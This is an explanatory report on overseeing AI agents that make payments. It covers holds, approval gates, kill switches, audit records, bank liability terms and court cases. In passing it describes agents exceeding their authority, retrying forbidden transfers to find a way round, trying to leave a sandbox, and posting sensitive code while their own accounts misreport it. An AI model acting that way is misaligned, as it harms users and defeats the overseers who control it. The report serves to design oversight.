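### When a valid payment buys the wrong thing

An agent can pass all of these checks and still buy something its user doesn't want. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan mention an AI travel agent that books non-refundable flights for the wrong week. The agent had permission, the payment was valid, and the airline will provide the flight it sold.

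In the trainers example, the agent might write size 9 for a user who wears size 7. If she confirms the conditions without noticing, the shop will find that the basket matches them. Someone could also mislead the agent before it signs anything. Aviv and colleagues conclude that valid signatures alone don't ensure a purchase reflects the user's intent if someone has manipulated the information behind it. They identified 48 threats to AP2 systems and rated eight as high risk in at least one set-up.

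More precise conditions prevent some wrong purchases. A traveller could specify the dates and require a refundable fare, which would also let her cancel if the agent had misunderstood something else. But she has to think of the right conditions in advance, and setting enough of them could take as much effort as booking the flight herself.

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, of the company Evolutionairy AI, propose keeping a payment provisional until someone has established whether the agent did its job. Their system would weigh receipts, test results and other evidence by type, and would release a significant sum only if the evidence met the standard the parties had agreed. Language models could help to judge the evidence but wouldn't decide alone, because their judgements vary with the wording of a question and are biased towards longer answers.

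The proposal depends on software first turning the user's request into an accurate formal statement of the task. If that statement contains the wrong week, a flight booked for that week will pass the later check. Sellers would also have to wait for their money, and many would probably charge more or refuse.

Many valid payments can also add up to a total that nobody wanted, which Zhang, Xiang and colleagues class as misuse under valid authorisation. AP2 can limit this with a total budget. A mandate for 12 monthly payments of up to $200 allows $2,400 in a year. If it also carries a total budget of $1,000, the card provider has to add up the earlier payments and refuse any new payment that would exceed the budget, so the agent can make only five payments of $200.

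However, the budget applies to a single mandate. A user who signs three mandates with budgets of $1,000 each has authorised $3,000 and may not have noticed. Her bank could apply a single limit to everything her agents spend only if it could see all her payments, not just those on one card.

### Holds before irreversible steps

A hold gives people time to find a wrong payment while the company can still cancel it. If an agent makes 20 payments a minute at £400 each, a two-hour hold on all of them would tie up £960,000 in 2,400 waiting payments. If the company holds only payments to new recipients, and these make up 2% of the total, the number waiting falls to 48, worth £19,200, which a small team could review.

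Many tasks have a natural point for a hold just before the step that is hard to reverse, so the agent can do most of its work without delay. An agent can reserve a hotel room with free cancellation, then wait before it pays for a nonrefundable airfare. An agent that manages freight can prepare a diversion, then wait to order it until shortly before the ship has to change course.

The company also has to decide what happens if nobody reviews a payment before the hold ends. If the system releases the money, a faulty payment from Friday evening goes through over the weekend. If it cancels the payment, a supplier may go unpaid because a reviewer was ill. Cancelling makes more sense for a large transfer to an unknown account, and releasing for a routine payment to a long-standing supplier. Before doing either, the system should check the mandate again, because the mandate may have changed during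 the hold.

### How many payments one person can approve

An approval gate requires a person to approve a proposed payment before it is made, so it can catch mistakes that no rule describes. Suppose a reviewer needs three minutes to check an invoice properly by finding the original order, comparing the account number and confirming that the goods arrived. She can check 140 invoices in a seven-hour day. An agent proposing 20 payments a minute reaches that number in seven minutes, so the company would need 60 reviewers working at once to keep up. One failure that Reid and colleagues examine is oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene.

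A reviewer who can't keep up will probably approve requests they haven't checked. Psychologists call uncritical acceptance of a machine's advice automation bias, and experiments have found it in pilots and doctors. The Citigroup trader who overrode warnings with one click was confirming their own order, so that case is better evidence about long lists of warnings than about independent reviewers. None of this evidence shows how many payments one person can safely approve in a day.

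A company can measure how well a reviewer catches an agent's errors by mixing deliberately wrong requests in with the real ones. If she rejects 45 of 50 wrong requests, she catches about 90% of such errors, give or take eight percentage points. Repeating the test with a heavier workload would show when her detection rate starts to fall. The wrong requests should resemble the agent's likely mistakes, since a reviewer who spots an absurd amount may still miss a changed account number.

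Supporters of approval gates can argue that people need to approve only rare, large or irreversible actions. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payment requests a day, and the largest 140 account for 80% of the money. A reviewer who rushes through all 1,000 might catch half of the wrong payments. If she checks only the largest 140 carefully and catches 90% of the wrong ones among them, she stops 72% of the misdirected money, provided errors are no more common among small payments. A limit on total payments can restrict losses from the small ones she doesn't review.

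A company can use the cost of a human check to decide which payments need approval. At £30 an hour, three minutes of a reviewer's time cost £1.50. If one in 1,000 payments to familiar suppliers is wrong and the reviewer always catches the error, checking is worthwhile for payments above £1,500. If one in 50 payments to new recipients is wrong, it is worthwhile above £75. A single threshold for all payments would therefore waste time on familiar suppliers or miss small payments to new recipients that are worth checking.

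Software can also reduce unnecessary requests for approval. Zhou and Zhang describe one system that plans its work to fit the organisation's rules so that it needs fewer approvals, and another that applies the user's standing instructions and asks only about cases they don't cover.

The reviewer also needs to see the exact payment, because a summary written by the agent may leave out the detail that makes the payment wrong. In one design that Zhou and Zhang survey, the user approves a standard description of the action, and the intermediary that holds the credentials carries out only an action that matches it.

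### Separating the proposer from the approver

Many companies don't let the employee who adds a new supplier approve that supplier's invoices, because one dishonest or careless person could otherwise pay anybody. An agent with both logins removes this safeguard. It could change a supplier's account number in one task and pay the invoice in another, and each record would show an authorised user.

Gong and colleagues would give every agent its own registered identity, so that the system could recognise the same agent on both sides of a payment. Their design would also require some payments to be approved by a human who is independent of the proposal. Their test checked whether a required approval was present, but not whether the approver was independent or understood the payment.

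A second agent that runs on the same model may be a poor substitute for a person, as it was for checking large stock orders. A fixed program that compares an invoice with the warehouse's delivery record would be a more independent check.

Payment protocols don't guarantee that a shopping agent and the checks on it are run by different companies. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) divides a purchase between five roles but allows one company to play several or all of them. A company that supplies the agent, the approval screen and the card details would in effect be checking its own agent.

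### Starting with a few cases

In a staged rollout, a company gives the system a small share of the work and increases that share as results come in. This reduces the number of actions per minute, and so the exposure, while the company knows least about the system.

The first stage has to be large enough to reveal a problem. If one payment in 100 is wrong, a company needs about 300 finished cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. HMRC set a cap of 50 cases a week when it restarted its child benefit checks, and at that pace 300 cases would take six weeks. Detecting an error that affects one payment in 1,000 with the same probability would require about 3,000 cases, which would take more than a year.

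Expanding a rollout after a set number of cases have ended well is safer than expanding it on fixed dates. Only finished cases count toward that number, because a company may not hear about a wrong payment until the supplier sends a reminder a month later. Because of this delay, a rollout that expands on fixed dates can reach full scale before the first complaints arrive.

A later change to the model, its instructions or its tools can make earlier test results irrelevant. Shajari's design therefore ties an agent's authority to the evidence that supports it. If a change means the old tests no longer apply, the agent may lose some authority until new tests justify restoring it. HMRC's experience shows why a company might want such a rule, but not how much harm a staged rollout prevents, since nobody ran the same process without the cap.

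### Stopping everything at once

A kill switch can shorten the time a faulty system keeps running, but staff must first notice the fault and find someone authorized to stop the system. If noticing takes 30 minutes, finding that person takes ten, and the stop takes another five to reach every server, an instant switch would save only five of the 45 minutes. An automatic trigger could save far more, for instance by stopping the agent whenever it makes three times as many payments as in a normal hour.

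The switch must also cancel the agent's credentials, but some systems check only whether a credential has expired, not whether anyone has cancelled it. If credentials last 15 minutes, the agent in the opening example could make another 300 payments, worth £120,000, after the company thought it had stopped the agent.

A working kill switch has to account for work that may already be under way. Zhou and Zhang point out that a helper agent can carry on after the agent that started it has changed its plan, and that an action can stay in a queue after its approval has ended. Staff therefore need to cancel every helper's credentials, empty the queues and ask each bank or supplier what it has already received.

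Stopping an agent partway through a task can itself cause damage. If the agent has cancelled one lorry but not yet booked the next, the goods are left at the port, so the company needs a plan for unfinished tasks as well as an off switch. It also needs to practise shutting the agent down, because it could otherwise discover during a real fault that the only person with the password cannot be reached.

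Suppliers have begun to sell tools that provide some of these controls. Blycha and colleagues describe a platform that NVIDIA launched in September 2026, which confines each agent to an isolated space on the computer and can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave. This might contain an agent that escapes its software limits, but it would not stop an agent from making a wrong payment through a permitted connection.

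### Records kept by the receiving system

An agent's own account of its work is a poor basis for finding errors, as the coding agent that posted sensitive code on a forum showed. For a payment, the bank and the supplier keep their own records of what arrived, when, and under whose credentials, and the agent can't edit them.

A record of an AI agent's payments limits losses only if it is checked promptly. A program could compare the bank's list of payments with the company's approvals every five minutes and trigger the kill switch if it finds a payment that nobody approved. A monthly comparison could leave the same payment undetected for weeks. The record should also include refused payments, since an agent that tries the same forbidden transfer 50 times may be about to find another way to make it.

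Gong and colleagues checked the records from their three designs against a list of 13 items that an investigator would need to reconstruct a payment. The design that connected the agent directly to the payment system recorded five, the one with checks in the agent's own software recorded seven, and the separate program recorded all 13. The counts show only whether each item was filled in, not whether its contents were true.

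They also examined 1,193 payments on a public blockchain, a shared record of transactions that anyone can read. The median payment was 10 cents. An outsider could verify who had paid whom, how much and when, but not who had authorised the agent or whether the buyer had received anything.

AP2's signed mandates and receipts are meant to fill part of that gap. Together they show what the user approved, what the shop offered and what the processor charged. The protocol doesn't specify how long each company must keep its part, or how someone with a complaint can obtain it. If the shop has deleted the mandate, a user may be able to prove that she paid $199, but not which shoes she asked for.

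## Who may freeze money, and who pays for an unauthorised action

Contracts, statutes and court rulings, most of which predate AI agents, determine who had the right to stop a payment and who bears the loss if nobody approved it. Even a complete record of the payment is not enough to establish either.

### Contract terms

Banks most often stop payments under their contract with the customer. In its online agreement, Citi (2026) reserves the right to refuse transactions "to maintain or restore security or performance to our systems". The clause sets no time limit and doesn't require Citi to give a reason. Citi also accepts liability in the agreement for losses if it fails to complete a transfer on time, with listed exceptions. If Citi held back a customer's rent payment by mistake, the customer would probably have to show that the security clause didn't cover the refusal.

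Brokers use similar terms. Wells Fargo Advisors can pause or reject a client's instructions at its "sole discretion" in cases involving exploitation, dementia or undue influence.

The European Union's second Payment Services Directive limits such clauses, and Britain has kept equivalent rules. A bank may block a card or another means of payment only for objectively justified reasons, such as suspected fraud. It must tell the customer why, before the block if possible and otherwise immediately afterwards, unless this would compromise security or break the law. The bank must lift the block once the reason no longer applies. Bank of America's letters, which didn't mention the freeze for months, would have been hard to defend under these rules.

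### Holds with a legal time limit

Some statutes and regulators' rules give a bank, a broker or the police a specific power to delay payments.

| Rule | Who decides | Ground | Longest stop | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024, in force since 30 October 2024 | The bank | Reasonable grounds to suspect that someone else's fraud led the customer to make the payment | Until the end of the fourth business day after the bank receives the order | By the end of the next business day, with reasons, unless this would be unlawful |
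| Singapore's Protection from Scams Act 2025, in force since 1 July 2025 | The police | Reasonable belief that the person will send money to a scammer | 30 days, renewable up to five times | The police try to persuade the person first and use an order as a last resort |
| Rule 2165 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, as amended in 2022 | The broker | Reasonable belief that someone is exploiting a client who is 65 or older, or who has an impairment that prevents self-protection | 15 business days, extendable by 10 and then by 30 | Within two business days |

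A British bank may use the delay only to contact the customer or someone else, such as the police, who can help it decide. It must also cover any interest and charges the customer incurs because of the delay. The bank therefore bears part of the harm of stopping a legitimate payment, a harm German banks could largely ignore when they blocked PayPal. But this doesn't compensate a customer who loses a flat because her deposit arrived four days late.

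Singapore's orders can last up to 180 days in total and can cover a person's accounts at several banks. The police can release money for living expenses, and the person can appeal to the Commissioner of Police. The law is meant for victims who insist on paying a scammer despite warnings, so a short hold would achieve little. The police make the decision, rather than a bank's fraud model, because an order takes away a competent adult's control over her own money.

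The British and Singaporean rules don't fit an AI agent's simple error. If an agent misreads an invoice and sends £4,000 to the wrong supplier, nobody has defrauded the customer. Her bank could use the British rule only if it reasonably suspected fraud, perhaps because the account was new. Otherwise it would have to rely on its contract with her.

Money laundering law allows much longer stops with much less notice. Under Britain's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a bank that suspects a payment involves criminal property can ask the National Crime Agency for consent to proceed. The agency has seven working days to refuse. A refusal stops the payment for 31 days, and a court can extend this by up to 186 more. The bank usually can't tell the customer about the report, because tipping off a suspect can be a crime. A customer who gets a vague reply therefore can't tell whether the bank is obeying the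 law or has lost her file. Police can also ask a magistrates' court to freeze an account, normally for up to two years.

### When a machine makes the decision alone

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Freezing the account that holds someone's only income probably meets that threshold, but declining a £40 purchase probably doesn't.

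Article 22 of the regulation allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when she has explicitly consented. For decisions based on contract or consent, she can give her side, contest the outcome and demand that a human step in. The regulation's introductory text lists fraud and tax-evasion monitoring among the purposes for which a law may authorise fully automated decisions. An institution can therefore freeze money automatically under European law, but it needs a legal basis and usually a working appeal process.

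In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company makes an automated decision when it produces a credit score, if a lender "draws strongly" on that score when deciding whether to enter a contract. A lender had refused a woman a loan based on a score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, which argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The judges reasoned that accepting this argument would leave people without effective protection, since the lender often can't explain the score and the agency would deny having decided anything.

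The case concerned credit, but the same reasoning probably applies to a fraud score. If a bank freezes every account that an outside supplier scores above 850, the supplier's score is in effect the decision. This may be true even if a clerk confirms each freeze, if the clerk has no other evidence. In February 2025, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles a company actually applied to their data. Giving them a complicated formula doesn't meet this duty.

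Britain has relaxed its version of the rule. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has let organisations make most significant decisions automatically if they tell people, let them respond and offer human review. Decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health records, remain more restricted. The act treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. If HMRC repeated its first launch today, how the act classified its decisions might depend on whether temporary staff could meaningfully assess a case with little more than a travel record.

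The EU AI Act places stricter duties on a list of high-risk uses. The list includes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but expressly excludes those that detect financial fraud. It also includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or revoke them. An AI system that blocks a card for suspected fraud can therefore be exempt from duties that apply to one that stops child benefit, even if both leave the same family without money. Simple data matching may also be exempt, because the act's definition of AI generally excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The duties for the listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

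### How an agent binds someone else

A person can bind the one she acts for, the principal, to a contract if she has actual or apparent authority. Actual authority comes from what the principal has told her. It can be express, as in an instruction to buy two concert tickets for up to $400 each, or implied, when she needs some discretion to complete a task. Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led an outsider to believe.

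Suppose a retailer tells a supplier that Anna does all its buying but privately limits her to £10,000. If she orders £15,000 of heaters, she has exceeded her actual authority. The retailer probably still has to pay, because it presented her as its buyer and the supplier had no reason to suspect a limit. If the supplier had seen a mandate with the £10,000 limit, it could not reasonably have believed she was allowed to spend more.

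Judges don't usually extend agency law directly to software. Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, quotes Duke law professor Deborah DeMott as saying that an AI system "lacks capacity to be an 'agent' in a common law agency relationship". It can't owe duties or be sued for breaking them. The usual alternative is to treat the software as its user's tool.

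Treating the software as a tool can be harsher on the user than agency law. The retailer would not have been bound if Anna had exceeded both her actual and her apparent authority. A tool has no authority to exceed, so if the retailer's software orders £15,000 of heaters, the supplier can argue that the retailer itself placed the order. Courts could soften this by asking whether the supplier should have noticed that something was wrong, much as they would when considering apparent authority. Mondaq's 2025 article on purchases by AI agents notes that courts had not yet applied agency principles to autonomous AI.

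US commercial law recognises contracts made by software. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that almost every state has adopted, defines an electronic agent as an automated means of acting without review by a person. Under the act, two such agents can form a contract even if no human knew of their actions or the resulting terms. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, courts can't reject a contract merely because an electronic agent took part, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

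According to the model law's official commentary, whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for its results. The law's drafters foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously and left courts room to adapt the definition. The law also lets someone who mistypes an order on a website sometimes cancel it if the site offered no chance to correct the error. This protects a person dealing with another party's software, but it doesn't clearly protect a user whose own agent made the mistake.

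### Moffatt v Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused him the discount.

In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees. It held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate, and that Moffatt could rely on the chatbot's answer without checking it against another page of the same website.

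In the Air Canada chatbot case, the tribunal ruled that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it is a fixed page or a chatbot. The tribunal summarised the airline's defence as amounting to a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". Better Markets attributes that claim to Air Canada, but the phrase is the tribunal's, so the case is weaker evidence that companies openly argue this than retellings suggest.

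The ruling doesn't bind other courts. It also concerned wrong information, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether the chatbot could make a contract or move money. Moffatt relied on a company's software, whereas a bank customer whose shopping agent overspends chose the software herself.

### Quoine v B2C2

The second case involved software on both sides of a trade. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, to use when the program couldn't find enough market data. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

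In April 2017 Quoine failed to update some of its systems after changing passwords. Its price-quoting program lost access to outside data and stopped placing orders, so few offers remained on the exchange. Quoine's software then calculated that some customers who had borrowed to trade no longer had enough collateral, and automatically bought ether to close their positions. The best remaining offers were B2C2's, at about 250 times the market price. B2C2 received more than 3,000 bitcoin for about 309 ether. Quoine's chief technology officer noticed the trades the next day and reversed them.

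Quoine was able to reverse the trades, but it had no authority to do so because its terms made completed orders irreversible. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal held that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by reversing them. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew about. But no human had known of the trades when the programs made them, so the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known or intended from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. It found that he had not set the price believing that only someone making a mistake would ever accept it, so the trades were valid.

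One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. He thought it would be fair to undo a trade if any reasonable trader who learned of it would immediately see that something had gone badly wrong. An advantage of this approach in cases involving AI agents is that a court could judge the price without reconstructing anybody's state of mind.

The majority's test relies on the program being deterministic, meaning it always responds to the same input in the same way. The programmer therefore knows a good deal about what the program will do. A language model's developer can't foresee each purchase the model makes, and the user may have typed only "get this camera before the sale ends". The court didn't decide whose knowledge would count when a language model makes the purchase. Courts may therefore disagree about whether someone who profits from another party's faulty agent must return the money.

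### A customer who gave an agent her password

American law limits what consumers lose through unauthorised transfers. According to Mondaq, the cap is typically $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards, if the customer reports the problem properly. A customer who ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days can lose more from later transfers.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act defines an unauthorised transfer from a bank account as one that someone other than the customer starts without actual authority and that brings the customer no benefit. But if the customer gave that person the means of access, such as a card or password, the person's transfers count as authorised until the customer tells the bank that they no longer are. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, which implements the act, this holds even when a relative or colleague does more than the customer allowed.

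Software isn't a "person" under the regulation, so a court could treat the agent as the customer's tool and find that she started the transfer herself, or it could treat the company behind the agent as the person to whom she gave the password. Either way, she would probably bear the loss if the agent misunderstood. The result is different if a criminal gets in, because she didn't willingly give the criminal access.

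| What happened | Who probably bears the loss under federal law | Citi's AI clause |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misunderstands the customer and pays the wrong person | The customer | The customer |
| The agent pays someone after she has told the bank to stop accepting its transfers | The bank | Not addressed |
| A thief steals the password from the agent's developer | The bank, above the cap | The customer |
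| A criminal posing as an AI agent tricks her into giving the password | The bank, above the cap | Unclear |

The act overrides conflicting contract terms, because consumers can't sign away their rights under it. It also makes the bank prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. Carelessness doesn't raise the cap on the customer's liability, so the cap protects even someone who wrote her PIN on her card. But no court seems to have applied these rules to an AI agent, and a bank could argue that a customer who gave her password to a developer accepted the risk of a leak.

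Credit cards follow a different test. Use is authorised if the user had actual, implied or apparent authority. In *Towers World Airways v PHH Aviation* (1991), a company gave a fuel card to a man who managed flights on its jet, and he charged about $89,000 of fuel for charter flights that the company had not agreed to pay for. A federal appeals court held the company liable because giving him the card made him appear authorised to the fuel sellers. An AI agent with a stored card number could appear authorised to a shop in the same way. Citibank's card agreement also makes cardholders pay for transactions by people they let use the account, even if the cardholders "did not intend to be responsible".

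If a cardholder does win, the card issuer usually refunds them first and can then recover the money from the shop's bank, and ultimately from the shop, unless the shop has good evidence that the customer authorised the purchase. Shops therefore have a reason to turn away agents that can't supply such evidence.

Businesses have less protection, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers only consumers. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs most business transfers, a bank that follows a commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith can often treat an order as the company's own, even if nobody authorised it. If a small firm's AI agent holds the right codes, the firm may have little basis for disputing a payment the agent sends without authority.

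### Citi and Wells Fargo

Banks rewrote their terms in October and November 2026, around the time they began blocking outside agents. As the press reported, Citi puts the whole risk on customers. In its new Section H, Citi treats everything an agent does with a customer's credentials as authorised, even actions that contradict her instructions. It does the same if the agent's credentials leak to strangers. Citi also says it has no duty to investigate whether an action was authorised, and it requires the customer to monitor the agent.

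The clause makes customers responsible for an agent's errors and excesses "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". The sentence on leaked credentials lacks that exception, although federal law limits its effect anyway. Section H doesn't apply to Citi's own AI tools. A spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* said the bank wanted to clarify the risks.

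Citi has said publicly that it doesn't permit outside agents to log in, but Section H of the terms only cautions customers against using them.

Wells Fargo's summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), states that from 24 November the bank "may" treat requests made through an outside AI tool as if they came from the customer. The bank can also block such tools. National Law Review describes the full Section 15 in stronger terms, saying it treats every transaction an agent starts as authorised. This is harder to confirm from the bank's own summary.

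The most unusual reported term requires Wells Fargo customers to keep proof that they have withdrawn an agent's permission, and holds them liable until they tell the bank. Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish account of American press reports, describes this term, but the bank's summary doesn't mention it among customers' responsibilities for managing a tool's access. A spokesperson explained that customers can give and withdraw permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't see it. That is a fair reason to require notice, and federal law also makes the customer's protection depend on notifying the bank. The case for requiring proof that the customer told the agent is weaker, because the agent might carry on regardless. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at the information company Wolters Kluwer, asked what would happen if it did.

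Wells Fargo applied much the same policy to people before it mentioned AI agents. The May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) made customers responsible for a human representative's transactions, "including those you did not want or intend", unless the law prohibited this. It also offered tools that let customers restrict some representatives to viewing an account. Software that uses a customer's own password has no such restriction.

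JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors "There's a liability transfer" when customers use outside agents, according to More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) reports that the retailer Target treats purchases through AI agents as authorised by the customer.

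### American Express's promised protection

American Express, by contrast, has announced protection for mistaken purchases by registered AI agents, Fortune (2026) reported in April. Kiplinger later told readers that the company was the only credit card provider currently offering such cover. But American Express' *The next generation of commerce* (2026) describes the protection as something the company will provide "in the future". The list of registered agents was still "coming soon", and the technical rules for registering them were unfinished.

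The published terms apply to US credit cards. The agent must be registered and must send American Express a statement of what the cardholder wanted, which the cardholder must have confirmed. If the purchase differs from that statement, she must first try to return it. American Express would then cover the full price and other reasonable charges that resulted directly from the error.

A traveller who confirmed the right dates could claim if her agent booked the wrong week. The shopper who confirmed size 9 by mistake probably could not, because her agent bought what the statement described. American Express may also refuse claims over subjective requests, such as a request for the "best" hotel, where nobody can verify whether the agent failed.

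This limits the company's risk, but it leaves people unprotected when they give open-ended instructions, even though handling such instructions is much of what makes an agent useful. The cardholder also depends on the agent to send the evidence. If the agent lost or never sent her confirmed statement, it could make a clear mistake without triggering the protection.

### Rules and rulings of 2026

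No binding rule specifically settles who pays when a consumer's AI agent exceeds its authority, though some new laws affect parts of the question. Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, or that somebody else shares the blame.

In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco, Maxine Chesney, ordered the AI company Perplexity to stop its shopping agent from entering customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. She found that the agent probably had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court soon paused the order. The case concerns access, so it doesn't resolve whether a customer has to pay for something her agent shouldn't have bought.

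In a December 2025 oversight report, FINRA warned that agents may act "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*). Actual and intended authority can differ. The shop owner who gave an agent her banking password so that it could read her account technically granted it far more authority than she intended. The report is guidance and created no new duties, but brokers already have to supervise their business and can't leave that to an agent.

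In April 2026, US banking agencies revised their guidance on model risk for the first time in 15 years, but excluded AI agents as too new and fast-changing, according to Better Markets.

### Who should bear the loss

The case for making customers pay is that the customer chooses the agent, writes its instructions and benefits when it works, while her bank sees a valid login and can't know what she asked for. If banks had to refund every purchase that a customer said her agent had misunderstood, some people would keep the goods and claim the money back, and customers who never use agents would help pay for the refunds.

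Citi requires customers to monitor their agents, but customers can do little to prevent most mistakes. Suppose each user faces a 0.1% chance a year of a mistaken $2,000 transfer, an expected loss of $2 a year. Checking the agent for one minute a day would take about six hours a year, worth $91 at $15 an hour. Monitoring would therefore cost users far more than it could save, so most would sensibly ignore the requirement.

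Banks could prevent some losses more cheaply by offering credentials that let an agent only read account information, or only pay approved bills up to a limit. They can also spread the cost of rare large losses over millions of accounts. Having to cover losses would give banks a reason to prevent them, just as the protection for stolen cards gives them a reason to improve security. But a bank that had to pay for every outside agent's mistakes would have good reason to block all of them, including reliable ones that could find its customers a better savings rate.

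The developer is the only party that can change how the agent behaves. In the same example, total expected losses are $2 million a year. If the developer could prevent 80% of them by spending $300,000 on a confirmation step before unusual payments, society would save a net $1.3 million. Without liability, the developer might not add the step, because the losses fall on its users. Better Markets argues that a company which deploys an agent should be responsible for the agent's actions, and that the developer, the data provider and others could share liability when their systems combine to cause harm.

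This principle works well for a company's own chatbot, but it is less clear who deploys a personal assistant. The developer runs it, but the customer chooses to connect it to her bank. She would also have to prove that the agent failed to follow a clear instruction. The EU's new product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, cover software, but only for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data, so they don't compensate someone for a mistaken transfer.

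Lichtenberg describes the Agentic Risk Standard, proposed by a group that includes researchers from Microsoft and Google DeepMind. Under the standard, an independent account would hold an agent's fee until someone had verified the work. Providers would have to deposit security before their agents could handle a customer's money, and an insurer could promise to refund losses in return for a premium.

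The customer could then get her money back without winning a lawsuit, but the researchers expect pricing this risk to be the main difficulty. If one in 2,000 agents asked to exchange $10,000 loses all of it, the average loss is $5, and an insurer could charge a premium of $6. If the true rate is one in 200, the average loss is $50, and an insurer charging $6 would soon go bankrupt.
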